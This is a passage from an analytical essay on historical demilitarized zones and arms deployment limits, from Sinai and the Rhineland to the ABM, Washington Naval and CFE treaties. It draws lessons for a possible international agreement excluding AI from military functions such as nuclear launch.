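The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel allows them to review and amend its security arrangements by mutual agreement, and they have often done so. When Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, it agreed that Egypt could station 750 border guards along the Gaza frontier, in a zone where the treaty had allowed Egypt only police. After 2011, jihadist groups killed hundreds of Egyptian soldiers and police in northern Sinai, and Israel let Egypt bring in infantry, armor and aircraft well beyond the original limits. In 2021 the two armies formally agreed to a larger Egyptian force around Rafah.

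Without this flexibility the treaty might not have survived. Egypt might have had to choose between obeying the limits and controlling its own territory, and Israel did not want an Islamic State affiliate across the border. The procedure failed briefly in August 2012, when Egypt sent tanks toward the border without clearing the move with Israel. Egypt pulled some of them back after Israel complained.

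Flexibility also made the limits less clear. Israeli and Egyptian officers settled many of these changes privately, and permissions meant for an emergency stayed in force for years. By 2025, press reports put the Egyptian force in Sinai at around 40,000, compared with the treaty's combined ceiling of 26,000 for Zones A and B. Outsiders can't tell from that number alone whether Egypt was breaking the agreement, because they don't know how much of the increase Israel had approved.

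In January 2025 Israel's ambassador to Washington, Yechiel Leiter, accused Egypt of a serious violation of the two countries' peace treaty and said it was building bases suited to offensive operations. That September, Israeli officials asked the Trump administration to press Egypt over longer runways and over underground facilities that they thought could hold missiles. Egypt replied that its forces were there to secure the border against terrorism and smuggling, and that it had coordinated their presence with the other parties to the treaty.

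The argument continued into 2026. In *The Satellites Don't Lie*, an article on an Israeli news site, Glikman (2026) pointed to satellite images of underground military facilities in Sinai and to growing cooperation between Egypt and Turkey. In *A Diplomatic Agreement as an Exercise in Deception?*, a Hebrew opinion column, Huberman (2026) argued that Egypt had been violating the demilitarization for a decade and that Israel had failed to stop it. In April, on the anniversary of Israel's withdrawal, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi reaffirmed Egypt's commitment to sovereignty and the peaceful resolution of conflicts (The Middle East Observer, *El-Sisi Reaffirms Sovereignty and Peace in Sinai Liberation Anniversary Address*, 2026).

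Some of the disputed projects appear to be civilian. Ayoub (2026), in *The iron tracks of Sinai*, called for rigorous Israeli scrutiny of a 500-kilometer Egyptian railway project across the peninsula, arguing that capabilities matter more than diplomatic reassurance. A railway that carries containers can also carry tanks. But the treaty doesn't forbid railways, and it commits the two countries to reopen and maintain the ones between them and to consider building more. The Arabic-language site Nafezat Misr took the opposite view from Ayoub in *Sinai in the Mirror of the Israeli Media* (2026). It described the new roads, railways and ports as tying Sinai more closely to Egypt's economy and accused Israeli media of portraying them as a danger.

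Both readings can be correct. Developing Sinai gives Egypt more to lose in a war, but it also shortens the time an army would need to reach the border, so the same limit on forces gives Israel less warning. Even so, neither government had renounced the treaty, and Israel was taking its complaints to Washington and the press rather than sending its army into Sinai.

### The Rhineland and a violation that everyone saw

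The Rhineland is the best-known failure. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, barred German troops and fortifications from all German territory west of the Rhine and from a 50-kilometer strip on the east bank. The zone left Germany's industrial west open to a French advance. This protected France and its allies Poland and Czechoslovakia, because Germany could not easily attack in the east while its west was exposed.

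Germany accepted the demilitarization of the Rhineland in the 1925 Locarno treaty, which it helped negotiate, so the usual explanation for the zone's failure, that Germany never agreed to it, is only partly true. Germany also accepted its western borders in the treaty, and Britain and Italy became guarantors. For a few years, the zone had German consent, an outside guarantee and great powers on both sides of the agreement. In return for better relations, the Allies ended their military occupation of the area in 1930, about five years ahead of schedule. This removed the only physical enforcement of the limit and left Germany with less to gain from continuing to comply.

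On March 7, 1936, Adolf Hitler sent roughly 20,000 soldiers into the demilitarized Rhineland, of whom only about 3,000 went on toward the French frontier. He announced the move in a speech the same day, so no inspector was needed to detect it. France had a much larger army but did not respond with force. Its generals overestimated the German force by counting paramilitary groups as soldiers, and they had no plan for a limited operation without general mobilization. Britain didn't want to fight over German troops on German soil. Italy was at odds with Britain and France over its invasion of Ethiopia and didn't want to help them.

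The terms of the guarantee made inaction easier. Under Locarno, the guarantors had to act at once only if a flagrant violation amounted to unprovoked aggression and made immediate action necessary. Lesser cases went to the Council of the League of Nations. The Council found that Germany had broken the treaty, but no action followed. Hitler had also offered to negotiate a new demilitarized zone on both sides of the border, which would have required France to abandon its own fortifications. The offer was almost certainly insincere, but it exploited a real weakness, since many people in Britain thought a one-sided restriction on a great power could not last forever.

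Violating the demilitarized zone brought gains faster in the Rhineland than it would in Sinai. If Egypt sent an armored division toward Israel, it would still have to cross the desert and fight a war to gain anything. Germany gained as soon as its troops stayed, because it could then fortify the border, and each month made a French attack harder. France's best chance to respond came in the first days, when the violation looked least dangerous. This resembles Fearon's salami tactics, except that Germany's first step was large.

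Germany was also growing stronger relative to France every year, and had reintroduced conscription in 1935. Germany had accepted the zone when it was weak, and as its power grew it had less and less reason to respect the agreement. This was a clear case of the commitment problem, and better inspections would not have fixed it.

### Åland and the value of low stakes

The Åland Islands are a Finnish archipelago between Finland and Sweden, near the sea approaches to Stockholm and the Gulf of Bothnia. Britain and France destroyed a Russian fortress there during the Crimean War, and in 1856 Russia agreed with them not to fortify the islands again. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders, who speak Swedish, wanted to join Sweden. The League of Nations settled the dispute in 1921 by leaving the islands with Finland and requiring it to respect their autonomy. Ten states then signed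 a convention that kept the islands demilitarized and made them neutral in wartime.

In the Åland Islands, as in Sinai, one state received the land and another received assurance that nobody would use it as a military base. The 1921 convention also allows Finnish warships to visit under certain conditions and, if an attack threatens the islands' neutrality, allows Finland to take defensive measures there until help arrives. Finland can therefore respond to a threat without first renouncing the agreement.

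The Åland Islands were remilitarized during both world wars, although people often describe them as demilitarized since 1856. Russia fortified them during the First World War, with the acceptance of its British and French allies, and Finland moved forces in during the Second. After each war, governments wanted the restriction back and restored it with a new treaty. In the 1940s the Soviet Union, which had not signed the 1921 convention, also obtained commitments of its own.

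Finland kept the Åland Islands demilitarized when it joined NATO in April 2023, even though the alliance might find them useful in a conflict with Russia. Some Finnish politicians and commentators have asked whether the arrangement still makes sense, and the government has held that it does. Changing it would mean reopening the issue with the islanders, Sweden and Russia for a limited military benefit, since Finland can already defend the islands in a war.

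Åland's demilitarized zone is weaker evidence than its long history makes it seem. It has no permanent international inspectorate, and governments have rarely wanted badly to break it in peacetime. It shows that a use limit can last a very long time when governments give up little by keeping it and several neighbors would object to ending it. An AI exclusion that covered something no government much wanted to do might last for the same reason.

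### The Golan and the loss of a partner

Israel and Syria have tried two kinds of zone in roughly the same area. The first came from their 1949 armistice, which demilitarized several pieces of land that Syrian troops had occupied on the Israeli side of the old border but did not settle who owned them. Israel treated the land as its own and sent in farmers. Syria regarded this as a violation, and its troops fired on the farmers. The two sides fought over the zones repeatedly until Israel took the Golan Heights in 1967. Because ownership was unsettled, farming a field could strengthen a claim to it, which gave Israel a reason to farm and Syria a reason to stop it.

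The 1974 agreement was much clearer. It established a strip of separation about 75 kilometers long, which UN observers patrolled and Syria administered as civilian territory. Both armies accepted the same limits on their forces near it. Within 10 kilometers of the strip, for example, each could keep no more than 6,000 soldiers and 75 tanks. The political scientist Lindley, who made the Golan one of two detailed case studies of buffer zones, classes it as a zone between states, monitored by third parties.

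The line between Israeli and Syrian forces on the Golan Heights stayed mostly quiet for decades, although the two countries never made peace and fought each other in Lebanon in 1982. Syria's government had no realistic hope of retaking the heights and Israel already held them, so neither had much to gain from breaking the arrangement. The Syrian civil war strained it. In 2014 an al-Qaeda affiliate captured 45 Fijian peacekeepers, and the UN moved most of its force to the Israeli-held side for several years.

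On December 8, 2024, rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad. Syrian soldiers had abandoned their positions, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, declared that the 1974 agreement had collapsed. Israeli troops entered the buffer zone and took the Syrian side of Mount Hermon. The UN called this a violation. Israel described it as a temporary measure to keep armed groups away from its border, but its forces built outposts and stayed. Syria's new government said it still accepted the agreement and wanted Israel to return to the old line.

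The two governments then negotiated through the United States and agreed in January 2026 to set up a channel for sharing information and preventing clashes. The agreement did not restore the separation line. Israeli troops were still in the zone at that point, and the UN force continued to operate alongside them.

This zone collapsed because Syria had grown too weak to promise anything, not because it had cheated or grown stronger, as Germany had in the Rhineland. Israel, the stronger party, decided that it was safer to hold the ground itself. The agreement had no plan for the fall of either government, and no outside power was prepared to make Israel wait while a new Syrian government established itself. Once Israeli soldiers were on Mount Hermon, which overlooks much of southern Syria, withdrawing also meant giving up a new advantage.

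Similarly, a government that stopped trusting its rival to control its own forces might abandon an AI agreement even if the rival had done nothing wrong.

### Korea and two limits in one armistice

The Korean armistice of 1953 allows a more direct comparison because the same enemies agreed on the same day to limit both where they could station forces and what weapons they could bring in. Each side pulled its forces back two kilometers from the front line, creating a zone about 250 kilometers long and 4 kilometers wide, according to doc.surf's *Korean Demilitarized Zone*. Both sides also agreed not to bring new combat aircraft, armored vehicles, arms or ammunition into Korea, except to replace worn-out equipment one for one with items of the same type and effectiveness. Inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were to watch five ports of entry in the North and five in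 the South.

The Korean armistice's ban on new weapons lasted less than four years. North Korea brought in modern jets and obstructed the inspection teams, and equipment could enter through places that no team was watching. In 1956 the US-led UN Command told the inspectors to leave the southern ports. On June 21, 1957, it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban. The United States deployed nuclear weapons in South Korea early in 1958. It was reacting to the North's violations, but it also wanted newer arms to defend the South more cheaply.

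The Korean demilitarized zone still exists, but the armistice's ban on new weapons collapsed. Since the same governments signed both limits after the same war, differences in hostility or outside support can't easily explain why only the zone survived. The ban became harder to obey as technology advanced, because factories stopped making the weapons of 1953 and each side feared that the other was modernizing. The difficulty of staying out of a strip of land barely changed. Soldiers on either side could also watch the zone themselves, but checking shipments at distant ports depended on inspectors, whom the host government could obstruct.

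The Korean armistice gives modest support to the idea that rivals can sustain a limit on use more easily than a limit on capability. It is only one case, and its limit on use was also easier to observe than its limit on capability. For AI, the limit on capability may be the easier one to observe, because large shipments of chips are easier to track than the permissions inside a military computer. The Korean experience could therefore also be an argument for restricting chips.

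The Korean demilitarized zone has survived without disarmament or even peace. Both armies built guard posts inside it, North Korea dug tunnels beneath it, and soldiers and civilians have died in many incidents. In 2018 the two Koreas agreed to remove some of the guard posts, but that agreement broke down in 2023 and 2024. The border areas on either side of the zone are among the most heavily armed in the world. American troops, nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul would probably have discouraged another war even without the zone. The zone can serve the more limited purpose of keeping two very large armies from running into each other by accident, which is close to the purpose of a rule against automated nuclear launch.

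### What the statistics add

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) asked why peace lasts after some wars but not others. For example, it had held between the two Koreas but repeatedly failed between India and Pakistan. Fortna analyzed roughly 50 ceasefires from international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997, counting each pair of opponents separately, rather than relying on a few famous cases, which can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones.

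The method, hazard analysis, estimates the risk that war will resume at a given time if it hasn't resumed already, so it can include ceasefires that were still holding when the data ended. Fortna also controlled for conditions that could make peace easier or harder regardless of the agreement, such as how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how the opponents compared in strength.

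Peace tended to last longer under stronger agreements. Demilitarized zones appeared to help, as did peacekeepers, explicit third-party guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes. Fortna argues that such measures change the incentives to attack, reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions and control accidents. Sinai has examples of each: an attacker would have to cross open desert, inspectors report to both governments, and liaison officers can telephone each other about a stray patrol.

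States that create a demilitarized zone often accept peacekeepers and a commission at the same time, and with so few ceasefires it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the zone. Several of the pairs also come from the same Arab-Israeli wars, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

A more serious objection is that agreements may reflect the chances of peace without affecting them, because states that expect to stay at peace may find it easy to sign a detailed agreement. In a hypothetical set of 80 ceasefires, half are easy and half are hard. Without a zone, 20 percent of the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones would fail. If states create zones in 30 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones, then even if the zones do nothing, 30 percent of the ceasefires with zones will fail, compared with 50 percent of those without.

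The bias can also make zones look much less effective than they are. If states create zones in 10 easy cases and 30 hard ones, and each zone halves the risk of failure, then 25 percent of the ceasefires with zones will fail, compared with 30 percent of those without.

In *Peace Time*, the book that followed the article, Fortna found that states usually invest more in keeping the peace when it is hardest to keep. If that is right, the simple comparison understates what agreements achieve. This finding doesn't fully settle the question for demilitarized zones, since these also depend on both armies' willingness to give up ground, which researchers find hard to measure. Two governments that each plan to attack again are unlikely to pull back first.

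In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen challenged the emphasis on agreements. They argued that a war ends for good when both sides have learned from fighting roughly what they could win by continuing. If outsiders force a ceasefire before then, at least one side may still believe it would do better by fighting and will want to renegotiate or go back to war. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure were more likely to fail, and argued that strong terms could do little to save a settlement that no longer matched what the parties expected from war.

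The type of outside pressure seems to matter. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) compared similar ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001, with and without outside pressure, to reduce the selection problem. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. One interpretation is that pressure that takes little effort can stop the shooting but fades soon afterward, whereas a state that has committed military forces tends to stay involved.

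The peace between Egypt and Israel suggests that a ceasefire reached under outside pressure can last if the outsider stays involved. In October 1973 the United States pressed Israel to stop fighting while it had an Egyptian army surrounded. Being stopped at that point could have been expected to leave Israel wanting to resume the war, but Washington remained involved for decades with money, observers and weapons. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) reviews ceasefires between states and similarly concludes that if outside pressure is a main reason for a ceasefire, it has to continue over the long term, because a ceasefire is more likely to collapse when the parties expect the outsider to lose interest.

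Charap and colleagues also examined the Minsk agreements, which were meant to stop the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The texts did not clearly define the coordinates of the security zone or the withdrawal of heavy weapons. International monitors could report violations but had no mandate to say who was responsible, and there were no penalties for noncompliance. When the parties missed deadlines, they kept up the formalities instead of renegotiating. Better drafting would have fixed some of these problems, but the largest was that the agreements did little about the security concerns behind Russia's intervention, so Moscow had little incentive to comply.

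All of this research concerns enemies that have just fought each other. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, so neither has recent battlefield evidence of what it could win, and they have no ceasefire line to help them decide where to set a limit. The statistical findings are a reason to take detailed terms and joint commissions seriously, but they are not a basis for estimating the probability that an AI agreement between the two countries would last.

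### Why open violations matter for AI

Although some parties cheated secretly, especially with weapons in Korea, the decisive break was open in each of these cases. Egypt publicly asked the UN to leave, Hitler announced his move in a speech, the UN Command announced its own, and Israel declared the Golan agreement void. The territorial record is therefore mostly evidence about whether anyone will enforce a limit after an obvious violation. An AI agreement would face that enforcement problem and the difficulty of detecting violations at all.

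Consent and symmetry only partly explain which zones held. Germany consented to the demilitarized Rhineland at Locarno, and the Golan limits were almost perfectly symmetrical, but both arrangements collapsed. The Sinai limits are lopsided and have lasted since 1982. Egypt has had a continuing benefit that it would endanger by breaking the agreement, and Germany had no such benefit by 1936. A launch exclusion would provide one only if both governments believed that automation by one would lead to automation by the other, and that both would then be less safe.

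A procedure for amending an agreement is useful when circumstances change faster than treaties do, as they do with AI. Egypt and Israel used theirs to deal with an unforeseen insurgency. But if the amendments are private and have vague end dates, the parties can later disagree about what the limit is. Korea's armistice also allowed amendments by mutual agreement, but this did not help once the two sides no longer wanted the same thing.

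| Case | Consent | Symmetry | Monitoring | Outside guarantor | Procedure for change | Outcome and cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN force in Sinai, 1956–67 | Egypt's, which it could withdraw | Force on Egyptian side only | UN patrols | Weak American assurances on the strait | None | Collapsed: Egypt withdrew consent in a crisis |
| Sinai since 1979 | Both parties, by treaty | Low; far tighter limits on Egypt | MFO inspections | United States, mainly through aid and observers | Mutual agreement, used often | Holding, with disputes over Egyptian forces and construction |
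| Rhineland, 1919–36 | Imposed, then accepted at Locarno | None; German land only | Allied occupation until 1930 | Britain and Italy | No practical one | Collapsed: Germany grew stronger and nobody enforced the limit |
| Åland since 1856 | Owner and neighboring powers | None; one territory | No permanent inspectorate | Treaty signatories | New treaties; emergency defense allowed | Holding, after lapses in both world wars |
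| Golan since 1974 | Both parties | High | UN observers | None with a duty to enforce | None for the fall of a government | Separation line broken in 2024: Syria's government fell and Israel moved in |
| Korean demilitarized zone since 1953 | Both military commands | High | Both armies and armistice bodies | United States for the South; China for the North | Mutual agreement | Holding, with many violations |
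| Korean ban on new weapons, 1953–57 | Both military commands | High | Inspectors at ports, whom the North obstructed | Same as for the zone | Mutual agreement | Collapsed: both sides wanted to modernize and checks failed |
| Minsk security zone from 2014 | Signed under military pressure | Disputed obligations | Monitors who could not assign blame | None with effective penalties | None that worked | Collapsed: unclear terms and little Russian incentive to comply |

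## What happened when treaties allowed a weapon but limited its deployment?

Treaties that restrict deployment let states keep improving a weapon, unlike the Korean armistice's ban on new weapons. The closest of these treaties to a limit on AI use is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It left laboratory research unrestricted, banned field testing of mobile and space-based systems, and allowed a small number of fixed interceptors. The treaty lasted 30 years.

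### Why the superpowers limited their defenses

An ABM system tries to shoot down nuclear missiles before they land. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to retaliate, so a national shield looked threatening. Its owner might attack first and then stop the few missiles the victim could still fire back. The simplest response was to build more missiles. The United States had already decided to put several warheads on each of its missiles, partly in response to the small system that the Soviet Union built around Moscow in the 1960s. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that a limit on defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", as Burr recounts in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001).

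The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometers and hold up to 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one area. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system. The United States kept a site in North Dakota but soon closed it because the limited protection didn't seem worth the running cost. By 1990 each side had more than 11,000 strategic warheads, so even if all 100 interceptors had hit their targets, they would have stopped less than 1 percent of the other side's warheads.

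The negotiators also wanted years of warning before either side could build a national defense. Large radars take years to build, so the treaty confined new early-warning radars to the edges of each country, facing outward, where they would be poor at guiding interceptors over the interior. Mobile systems particularly worried the negotiators because a state could stockpile them and then deploy them quickly. The treaty also barred both sides from giving antiaircraft missiles the ability to hit long-range missiles. These rules lengthened the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a forbidden national defense from what the agreement permitted.

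### Why the line fell at field testing

The limits depended on the type of system and its stage of development. The table shows the limits after 1974, as both governments understood them until 1985.

| | Fixed interceptors and radars on land | Fixed lasers and other new technology on land | Anything mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
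| Development and field testing | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Banned |
| Deployment | Up to 100 interceptors at one site | Banned unless both sides amended the treaty | Banned |

The treaty doesn't define "develop". American officials took development to begin when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing, and Soviet negotiators went along with this, although neither side sought a formal definition. This line suited the available methods of checking, because satellites could photograph a test range but couldn't show what physicists were calculating indoors. Each country watched the other with what the treaty calls "national technical means", mostly reconnaissance satellites, and both promised not to interfere with them or deliberately hide activities from them.

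In 1985 the Soviet Union tried to move the line between permitted and banned work on space weapons. Two years earlier, President Ronald Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program aimed at a national missile defense, partly in space. According to the CIA's 1986 paper *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities*, Moscow first asked for a ban that included scientific research on space weapons. Even its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, admitted that nobody could easily verify a ban on papers written inside a laboratory. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, shifted the argument to field tests. He told *Time* that if satellites could read license plates, they could certainly monitor those tests.

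In 1986 Soviet negotiators dropped the words "scientific research" but asked for a ban on building mockups of space weapons, even indoors, with laboratories open to inspection. The CIA noticed that this ban would have affected the two countries differently, stopping American work at an earlier stage. American companies often built mockups before anyone had chosen a design, while Soviet designers built them after the government had approved a weapon for full-scale development. An AI agreement that restricted "deployment" could have a similarly uneven effect if one country's armed forces try out software in working command posts and the other's keep it in a laboratory until it is finished.

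### The dispute over future technology

The ABM systems of 1972 consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. Negotiators knew that lasers might replace these parts, so they defined an ABM system by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and introduced the list of parts with the words "currently consisting of". In a separate statement, they agreed to discuss specific limits if either side created systems based on "other physical principles". The State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon that the treaty would not permit either country to deploy such systems.

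On October 6, 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the testing and development of systems based on new physical concepts and banned only their deployment. Under this "broad" reading, the United States could test an anti-missile laser in orbit. The "narrow" reading, which both governments had followed until then, banned such a test.

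Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the broad reading by arguing that "ABM system" meant only systems made of the three parts the treaty lists. The only limit on newer technology would then be the separate statement on other physical principles, which concerned deployment. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, found this hard to reconcile with the text, because the word "currently" would be pointless if the list were complete, and the separate statement itself refers to future inventions as "ABM systems".

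The negotiating record is less clear. In September 1971 an American negotiator asked whether the Soviet draft covered "any type of present or future components", and the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, agreed that it did. But Soviet negotiators kept objecting to limits on future systems for months. Harbour attributes this to a separate argument over fixed lasers on land and to Soviet worries about antiaircraft missiles. The Americans had made matters worse by concealing their laser research, under orders to keep the option of testing fixed lasers without drawing attention to it. Each side was trying to learn about the other's program while revealing little about its own, which made the record harder to interpret. Negotiators who wanted to exclude AI from a nuclear function would have the same reason to be vague about what their own systems could do.

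Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan on arms control, called the legal question ambiguous. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memo written the day after McFarlane's interview, he warned that reading individual sentences in isolation could hurt the United States. In 1983 American intelligence had found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and the American case against it depended on the treaty's overall purpose. Nitze also pointed out that the narrow reading left enough room for the whole planned SDI program of $26 billion over five years, so the government would be starting a dispute over freedom it didn't yet need.

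Eight days after the interview, Secretary of State George Shultz called the broad reading "fully justified" but said that SDI would stay within the narrow one. Congress then warned that it would not fund any test in fiscal years 1987 or 1988 that went beyond the narrow reading. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that both governments had followed the narrow reading for 15 years. In 1989 the Soviet Union acknowledged that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The Clinton administration formally restored the narrow reading in the 1990s.

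The limit survived this dispute because Congress wanted to keep it and controlled the funding. Congress might not be able to stop a president from loosening an AI limit that was secret or that cost almost nothing to break.

Allowing research also created pressure to stretch the limits on testing. In 1988 the Defense Department argued that it could legally test a space laser called Zenith Star against accelerating rockets. One of its reasons was that the rockets would be accelerating downward, whereas a real missile accelerates upward. Zenith Star never flew, but lawyers will make arguments like this when a government is spending billions of dollars on a technology that it is not allowed to test in the most direct way.

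### Why the United States left the ABM Treaty

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials worried more about small missile forces. North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and Iraq and Iran also had missile programs. A few dozen interceptors could do little against Russia's thousands of warheads but might stop a handful from North Korea. The deployment that the treaty prohibited had become more valuable to the United States, although the treaty's wording hadn't changed.

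Technology was also blurring the distinction the treaty depended on, between ABM systems and defenses against shorter-range missiles. The United States wanted better defenses of the second kind, which the treaty allowed, but the treaty didn't define the dividing line precisely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. In 1997 negotiators agreed that a defense against shorter-range missiles would be legal if neither side tested it against a target flying faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. This agreement never took effect, and critics of the treaty objected to such thresholds. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* urged the government to publish a list of tests that the treaty blocked, starting with a test of a ship-based interceptor against a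 target above those limits.

As Burr describes, the George W. Bush administration acknowledged that its plans violated the treaty and argued that the treaty was out of date. It didn't revive the broad reading. Its main complaint was the ban on testing mobile, sea-based and space-based systems, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001, and it took effect six months later.

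The United States placed its first new interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004, about two years after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended. It could move this quickly partly because the treaty had allowed engineers to develop and test the interceptors' basic design, since they were fixed and land-based. The treaty had delayed deployment for decades, but because it permitted development, a government that decided to leave could deploy soon afterward.

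Russia's first response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was mild. It stayed in START, the main treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but abandoned START II, a follow-up agreement that had never come into force. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* notes that Russia had earlier said an American violation of the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems as an answer to the withdrawal. This is some evidence for the old argument that defenses encourage more offensive weapons, but Russia might have wanted the new systems anyway, and Putin had reason to blame Washington for them.

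### Fewer battleships for weaker bases

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both capability and position. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament", according to the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). They capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. Japan accepted a lower cap than Britain and the United States. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to turn their Pacific island possessions into naval bases from which to challenge Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Article XIX, which contained the promise, also restricted Japan's outer islands.

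| | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Pacific bases it agreed not to strengthen | Pacific bases it could still strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | The Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians and other islands | Hawaii and the American mainland |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | Hong Kong and most of its Pacific islands | Singapore, Australia and New Zealand |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | Formosa and the Kurile, Bonin and Ryukyu Islands | Its main islands |

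France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each and had no part in the trade over bases.

Japanese admirals had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60, but the limit on bases could still make this a reasonable deal. Naval planners used a rough rule that a fleet lost 10 percent of its fighting strength for every 1,000 miles it sailed from its base, through wear, fuel shortages and damage it couldn't repair. Hawaii is about 3,400 nautical miles from Tokyo, so an American fleet with a strength of 5 would arrive with about 3.3, only slightly more than Japan's 3. From a fully equipped base on Guam, about 1,400 miles from Tokyo, the same fleet would arrive with 4.3. The limit on bases therefore did more for Japan's security near home than another 10 percentage points of tonnage would have.

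The United States gave up something Congress had shown little interest in paying for, and in return avoided an expensive race with Japan and kept parity with Britain. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew Japan would settle for 60 percent. Britain kept the right to build a large base at Singapore, which lay just outside the restricted area, and could reassure Australia and New Zealand.

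The ship limits worked for over a decade, but navies put their effort into whatever the treaty left open. They built heavy cruisers up to 10,000 tons, the size above which a ship counted as a capital ship, because the treaty didn't limit their number. They also converted unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, which the treaty explicitly allowed within separate tonnage limits. One of these, Japan's *Akagi*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty had limited the capital ships that admirals valued most in 1922, but by 1941 the carriers it let navies develop mattered more.

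Japan left the treaty more because of its ambitions than because of cruisers. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American naval assessment reproduced by Teaching American History, presents better relations in East Asia as the condition that made arms limits possible. Two companion treaties covered China and the Pacific islands. This political settlement broke down after the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931. Officers who regarded the naval ratio as a humiliation gained influence in Tokyo, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The tonnage caps and the limits on bases ended on the last day of 1936.

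Japan then laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship far heavier than the old limit of 35,000 tons. The United States was free to fortify Guam but did very little, and in 1939 the House of Representatives refused to fund improvements to its harbor. Japan captured Guam in December 1941, within days of attacking Pearl Harbor.

Tying the limit on bases to the ratio made the deal possible, but it also meant that the limit on bases couldn't last longer than the ratio. An AI launch exclusion traded for access to chips would carry the same risk of ending when that access ended.

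### Tank ceilings on Europe's flanks

In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited the tanks, armored vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each alliance could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. Negotiators expected the Soviet Union to pull forces out of Central Europe, and its northern and southern neighbors, especially Norway and Turkey, didn't want those forces to reappear near their borders. The treaty therefore set extra ceilings in northern and southern "flank" zones. According to NTI, these ceilings were meant to reduce the possibility of an encircling maneuver.

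The flank limits allowed a state to own a tank but not to keep it in a particular region. They were easier to check than most limits on deployment because governments exchanged detailed data on their holdings and sent inspectors to one another's bases. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Gorbachev accepted them in the last stage of the negotiations.

A year later the Soviet Union no longer existed. Part of the southern flank, once a quiet rear area, now lay along Russia's new border with Georgia and Azerbaijan. Russia had inherited only a share of the Soviet allowance and could keep no more than 700 tanks, 580 armored personnel carriers and 1,280 artillery pieces in its Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. Russia began asking for relief from the limits, and in December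 1994 it sent a large force into Chechnya, which lay inside the zone. At the November 1995 compliance deadline, the other members formally identified Russia as over the limit.

In May 1996, they agreed to revise the original terms rather than insist on them. The numerical ceilings stayed the same but applied to a smaller area, and Russia got three more years to comply. Russia also promised not to increase its forces in the original, larger zone. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996), Russia then had 1,897 tanks and 4,397 armored personnel carriers in that zone and had to remove 97 of the tanks and 697 of the carriers by May 31, 1999. In its case for ratification (*Senate Treaty Document 105-5*), the State Department acknowledged that NATO allies found some of Russia's and Ukraine's concerns reasonable.

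The compromise kept Russia in the treaty but accepted much of what Russia had already done. A state that broke a limit and then received a looser one could reasonably conclude that breaking the next limit would work too. Russia exceeded its flank ceilings again when it sent troops back into Chechnya in 1999. But enforcing the original limits, which were based on a 1990 map that no longer matched the alliances or borders, would have risked losing the inspections as well.

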